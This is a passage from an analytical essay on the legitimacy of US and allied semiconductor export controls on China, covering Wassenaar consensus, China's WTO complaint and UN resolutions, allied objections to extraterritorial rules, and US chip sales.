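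American officials could reply that selling tools does more lasting harm than selling chips, since a lithography machine can make chips for many years. That is a good argument if the aim is to hold back China's chip industry. But CSIS argues that the United States should sell critical technology to China to keep it dependent and preserve American leverage. If this reasoning justifies selling the H200, it also supports selling immersion machines, for which China has no comparable domestic supplier.

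The allies complain partly about a disagreement within the American government. The White House relaxed the chip rules while it sought better economic relations with China, but members of Congress have pressed for the MATCH Act. An allied government that gave up tool sales to satisfy Congress could not be sure that the president would keep blocking chip sales to China.

### What Washington offered in return

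The United States has not publicly offered to compensate the Netherlands or Japan for lost sales. In CoCom's early years, American aid far exceeded Western Europe's trade with the East, so governments had a strong reason to cooperate even if they lost some of that trade.

Since 2022 the allies have received smaller benefits. The United States blacklisted SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, which gave ASML, Nikon and Canon some protection from a future competitor. The Dutch regained sole control of licences for ASML's older immersion machines, and BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its expanded jurisdiction over foreign-made tools. The last two benefits required little of the United States, because they only spared the allies from American rules.

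Orders from new chip plants may indirectly compensate ASML for lost sales to China. Governments want more chips made at home, and ASML has projected that 5 to 10 per cent of the world's chip-plant capacity in 2030 will exist for geopolitical reasons rather than market demand, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. All of these plants will need ASML's machines. But ASML would get these orders whether or not the Netherlands restricted sales to China, so they give the Dutch government no extra reason to impose restrictions.

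The Senate version of the MATCH Act mentions "positive incentives" for cooperative allies without specifying any. Meanwhile, the United States has imposed steep tariffs on European goods, and CSIS warns that allies may fear further tariffs, or the loss of American weapons and intelligence, if they do not comply. CSIS also reports that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments, so it would be harder for Washington to tailor an offer to each ally's companies.

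## Whether controls made outside the regime are legitimate

The United States has offered its allies little in return for restricting their own companies, so it needs them to see the controls as justified. That depends only partly on whether the controls are legal. An export control is legal if the government that issues it has the authority to do so and breaks no binding obligation. It is legitimate if those it affects have good reason to accept it even when they lose by it. They may have consented to it, or been heard in a fair procedure that treated similar cases alike. They may also accept it for its results, such as keeping chips out of weapons programmes.

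A control can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The October 2022 rules had a basis in American law and may have slowed Chinese military research, but no other government had consented to them.

### The freedom to refuse a sale

The Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods* describes licensing as a matter of "national discretion", and that discretion includes refusing a chip sale that every other member would allow. If Russia could veto national controls, members would have discretion only to approve sales.

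While Russia is at war, it also has a poor claim to decide what other countries may refuse to export. New entries on the common list tend to restrict what Russia can buy, so it has a direct interest in blocking them.

This second argument covers only the entries that Russia blocked. It does not justify the October 2022 rules, which the United States is not publicly known to have proposed at Wassenaar beforehand. It also does not address the objections that members such as India or Turkey, which are not at war with Ukraine, might have had.

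Near-unanimity would be an intermediate standard. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024) records an October 2023 discussion among export control specialists, most of them European. Some expected governments to keep adopting proposals nationally where "quasi-consensus" existed in the regimes. The 2024 lists probably meet that standard, though outsiders cannot check. The specialists were sceptical about replacing consensus with majority voting. Members apply the lists voluntarily and might ignore decisions they had voted against, and the change would itself need unanimity.

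### The pledge not to target any state

The most serious objection is that the controls conflict with the Arrangement's own principles. Under those principles, the Arrangement "is not directed against any state or group of states" and does not impede "bona fide civil transactions". The October 2022 rules named China, served Jake Sullivan's aim of a large technological lead and covered chips that Chinese companies use for ordinary business. BIS also presented its tool controls as awaiting adoption at Wassenaar, which is a reason to judge them by those principles.

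Defenders of the controls reply that the pledge describes what members do together and does not bind their separate national policies. They add that the Arrangement also provides for cooperation to keep goods from military users when a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". If China mixes civilian and military industry, as BIS argued, few sales to it are clearly civil.

The second reply is reasonable for supercomputers and the most powerful AI chips, but less convincing as a reason to restrict a whole industry. BIS has since accepted that it can identify some civil uses, such as the recommender software it exempted in November 2026.

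The pledge is therefore a political argument against the American rules, although they do not break it. The Dutch, Japanese and EU lists comply more closely because they apply to China and to most other destinations alike. But these lists comply only in form if officials routinely refuse Chinese buyers in private.

### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it could not object there. In December 2022 it asked the United States for consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first formal step in a trade dispute. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) analyses the complaint, which relies mainly on two articles of the WTO's agreement on trade in goods.

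Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to similar goods bound for every other member. China argues that the United States breaches this rule by imposing stricter licensing on goods going to China. Article XI restricts export limits other than duties and taxes, and China argues that a licence requirement with a presumption of denial is such a limit.

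China also alleged that, before publishing the new requirements, the United States had told certain chip companies to apply for licences. It objected that the foreign direct product rule forces other WTO members to follow American policy. By China's count, the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements.

The United States agreed to talk but invoked Article XXI, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests. It described national security as a political matter that WTO judges could not review. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. Under WTO rules, the responding country decides whether such a request is well founded. The United States refused Russia but accepted Taiwan, and its ambassador noted in a letter that Taiwan claimed 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor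 revenue (Pagán, 2023).

The earliest precedent favours the United States. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing that discriminated against Eastern Europe, and lost by 17 votes to 1. But the governments that voted decided the case under the security exception, without first examining whether the licences broke Article I of the GATT.

More recent rulings are less favourable. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. Russia argued that each state alone decides when the security exception applies, and the United States largely agreed. China agreed with Ukraine that the panel could review the matter. The panel left governments wide discretion over what their security requires, but held that they must act in good faith and that judges can decide whether there is a war or "other emergency in international relations".

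The United States then lost several cases on that last condition. In December 2022 panels rejected its claim that security justified its duties on steel and aluminium and its rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. In the Hong Kong case the panel described an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states, so tension with China over chips might not qualify.

Jaffe thinks the United States would do better under another part of Article XXI, on goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment. This part does not require an emergency. Reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips would support the defence, but no panel has yet applied this part. Jaffe discusses a test proposed by another scholar, Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely an item is to reach the military, how sensitive it is and whether military tension exists. AI chips would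 probably pass, but a general-purpose tool for a plant that makes consumer memory might not.

Jaffe considers the case "a close call". It may never reach a ruling, since by Jaffe's account it had not gone to a panel more than three years after it began. If China won, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States has blocked appointments for six years.

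A procedural weakness in the American position is that Washington says each state must judge its own security needs but has also disabled the court that could review that judgement. But China has its own reasons not to press for a ruling. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and a ruling that narrowed the security exception would make such bans harder to defend.

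### China's resolutions at the United Nations

China has had more success in the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote. The Assembly first adopted China's resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology in December 2021, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021). The 78 supporters were a majority of those voting for or against, but only about 40 per cent of the UN's 193 members.

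The date shows that China was not simply reacting to the chip rules, which came ten months later, or to Russia's exclusion from new lists. China also objects to the supplier groups themselves. *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), the version the UN General Assembly adopted two years after the chip rules, notes "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes. It criticises attempts to impose unilateral measures through "non-proliferation control arrangements" and calls for those arrangements to be "transparent and inclusive". Even a unanimous Wassenaar decision on AI chips would not have satisfied China, because China would have had no part in it.

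The resolutions are recommendations and do not oblige any state to sell anything. The 2024 text does not specify which restrictions are "undue" or mention chips or AI. It also states that countries should not abuse the right to peaceful uses by using it to spread weapons, so an American official could accept most of the text and still defend the controls.

China had 27 co-sponsors for the 2024 draft, including Pakistan, Nigeria and Cuba. Russia was the only Wassenaar member among them. It supported the draft's demand for inclusive control arrangements while, according to Montenegro, keeping new members out of Wassenaar.

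The Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time in early December 2026. Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry called the margin large and said a "technology iron curtain" had no popular support, but the report did not give the number of votes. Repeated adoption shows that many governments dislike how supplier countries decide who gets technology, but it is weaker evidence that they oppose these particular controls.

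### The allies' objection to foreign jurisdiction

Allied governments have adopted many controls on chipmaking tools themselves and rarely dispute that some are needed, but they object to Washington deciding for them. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". By this argument, a rule could be legitimate if the Dutch government adopted it but illegitimate if BIS applied the same rule to a machine leaving the Netherlands.

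The United States defends its controls by arguing that a supplier may attach conditions to its own technology. If ASML buys a light source from a plant in California, the United States can refuse to export it, and may reasonably ask where the finished machine will go. This argument is strong when the American part is essential. It weakens as the connection does, and when a machine falls under American law because of one cheap controller chip, the rule looks more like a claim to govern another country's trade.

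China makes a similar argument about sovereignty, and in April 2026 it issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws applied beyond their borders. But China also claims authority over its own dual-use goods after export, so it has little basis for objecting to such control in principle, though it can still object to the reach and purpose of the American rules.

### Countries sorted without a voice

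The countries that BIS placed in the middle tier in January 2025, and the five for which it required licences in November 2026, have a different complaint, which is that they had no part in deciding how they were classified and no published standard they could meet to earn better treatment. Most of them buy AI chips, and Washington was not overriding their export policies. Malaysia was one of the five even though it required export permits of its own.

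No government has a general duty to consult its customers, and BIS had reason to think that restricted chips were reaching China through some of these countries. But BIS could have followed a fair procedure with little difficulty by publishing its criteria for diversion risk, hearing the governments concerned and setting a date for review. Wassenaar at least publishes its admission criteria, which include effective export controls and a sound record on non-proliferation, although meeting them does not guarantee entry.

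Even close allies may have little say in controls made outside the regime. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an American directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic, an AI developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Chips that a buyer already has are harder to withdraw than an online service, but new orders, spare parts and upgrades also depend on the supplier's government.

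One remedy is to make a country's access to chips depend on its conduct. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would certify how countries regulate advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The first steps would be a register of chips, followed by records of who holds them and random audits. The agency would also promote research and share benefits.

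Malaysia would then know what it must do to get chips, and could appeal to an agreed standard if the United States still refused. The plan would not remove the imbalance of power, because countries would join to get chips that a few countries control. Those few would also give up some freedom to favour their friends, which may be why they have not proposed the plan.

Japan has considered a more modest form of inclusion. According to CSIS, its trade ministry raised the possibility in April 2024 of working on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which are Wassenaar members.

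### When leaving a blocked forum weakens it

Scholars of international institutions have studied what happens when states dissatisfied with one forum turn to another. "Forum shopping" means choosing the most favourable of the existing forums. Marc Busch argued in 2007 that governments choosing a forum for a trade dispute also consider the precedent a ruling would set. That would help explain why China filed a WTO complaint but had not taken it to a panel.

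"Regime shifting" means moving rule-making itself to a different forum. In 2004, Laurence Helfer described how developing countries that disliked the WTO's patent rules took the subject to bodies dealing with health, biodiversity and human rights. They hoped to develop competing principles there and bring them back to the trade negotiations. China's UN resolutions follow this pattern closely, since they move the subject of export controls from small groups of suppliers to an assembly where buyers are the majority.

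Julia Morse and Robert Keohane used the term "contested multilateralism" in 2014 for cases in which dissatisfied states challenge a multilateral institution by using another one or creating a new one. The 2024 lists fit this only loosely, because the governments involved created no institution and objected to one member's veto rather than to Wassenaar's purpose or rules.

These studies suggest that work done outside a blocked forum supplements it if that work fills gaps, stays compatible with the forum's existing rules and can later be brought into them. They also suggest that such work weakens the forum if the main contributors stop bringing proposals to it, or if they can get what they want outside and no longer need to compromise.

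Most of the evidence from Wassenaar up to 2025 suggests that controls made outside the regime supplement it. Members kept amending the common lists, outsiders such as Taiwan and Israel kept following them, and the EU and the United States numbered their extra entries so that they could easily move them back. The Chaudfontaine Group noted in its account of the 2023 meeting that the regimes' other work, such as reviewing guidance and exchanging good practice, was proceeding normally.

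Wassenaar also shows signs of decline. It now settles mostly uncontroversial entries, and governments deal with quantum computers and advanced chipmaking elsewhere. If that continues, members will have less reason to send their best specialists to Vienna. The reported American travel restrictions are a more direct threat. The Chaudfontaine Group's specialists were divided about the future, but some warned that small separate arrangements have less legitimacy and encourage buyers to exploit differences between national rules.

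The American rules on AI chip buyers have affected Wassenaar less, because they classify countries and companies, which Wassenaar's lists were never meant to do. The MATCH Act could do more damage, because allies that expect Washington to impose its preferred result within months have little reason to spend a year negotiating technical limits in any forum.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to one broad one, because weaker states then find it harder to bargain together. The separate approaches to the Netherlands, Japan and Malaysia fit that description, but the EU's common list does not, because 27 governments acted together.

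### Consent and pressure in the main cases

| Case | Who consented | Main source of pressure | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American rules of October 2022 | No ally beforehand, though Taiwan later offered support | American control over foreign-made chips | Public comment after the rules took effect |
| Understanding of January 2023 | The Dutch and Japanese governments | American diplomacy, with wider use of American law as a possible threat | National rules published, joint terms secret |
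| Shared lists, 2024 to 2026 | Each adopting government, including all 27 in the EU | Little, apart from a modest American licence exception | Published laws, with a chance for the European Parliament to object |
| American licences for five countries, November 2026 | None of the five, as far as is known | Threats of import restrictions and further chip controls | Public comment after the rule took effect |
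| MATCH Act, not yet law | Allies could choose the legal means but not most of the result | A deadline, followed by American control | Debate in Congress, where allies have no vote |

The 2023 understanding is the hardest case to judge. American officials pressed for it, and they had already shown with Huawei that they could restrict foreign goods directly. But the Dutch left older immersion machines uncontrolled for another year, even though this reportedly dissatisfied Washington. They could refuse part of what Washington wanted, so their agreement was more than a formality. The shared lists have the best claim to consent, and Russia's veto also justifies them more clearly than it does the other controls.

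### American chip sales and the security argument

The American defence at the WTO and the case for allied restraint both depend on the claim that these goods threaten national security. BIS weakened that claim in January 2026 when it opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200. The tariff on those chips weakened it further, because it raises money without making them less useful to a military laboratory.

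The administration can reply that security policy involves degrees of risk and that it attached conditions to the sales. A government may also decide that an older chip has become less dangerous as newer ones appear. That would explain changing the technical limits, but not why the government should profit from each sale.

The sales would help China argue that the United States is protecting a commercial lead, particularly alongside Sullivan's remarks. They would not necessarily defeat the American defence at the WTO, because panels have given governments wide discretion to decide what their security requires. But a panel testing for good faith could ask why BIS considered the same chip too dangerous to sell in 2025 and acceptable in 2026.

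The sales weaken Washington's claim that it should set the rules for its allies more than they weaken the security case for controlling chipmaking tools. The United States has not relaxed its controls on those tools in the same way. The Netherlands can still refuse to license an immersion machine on public security grounds, but it has more reason to insist on making that judgement itself.
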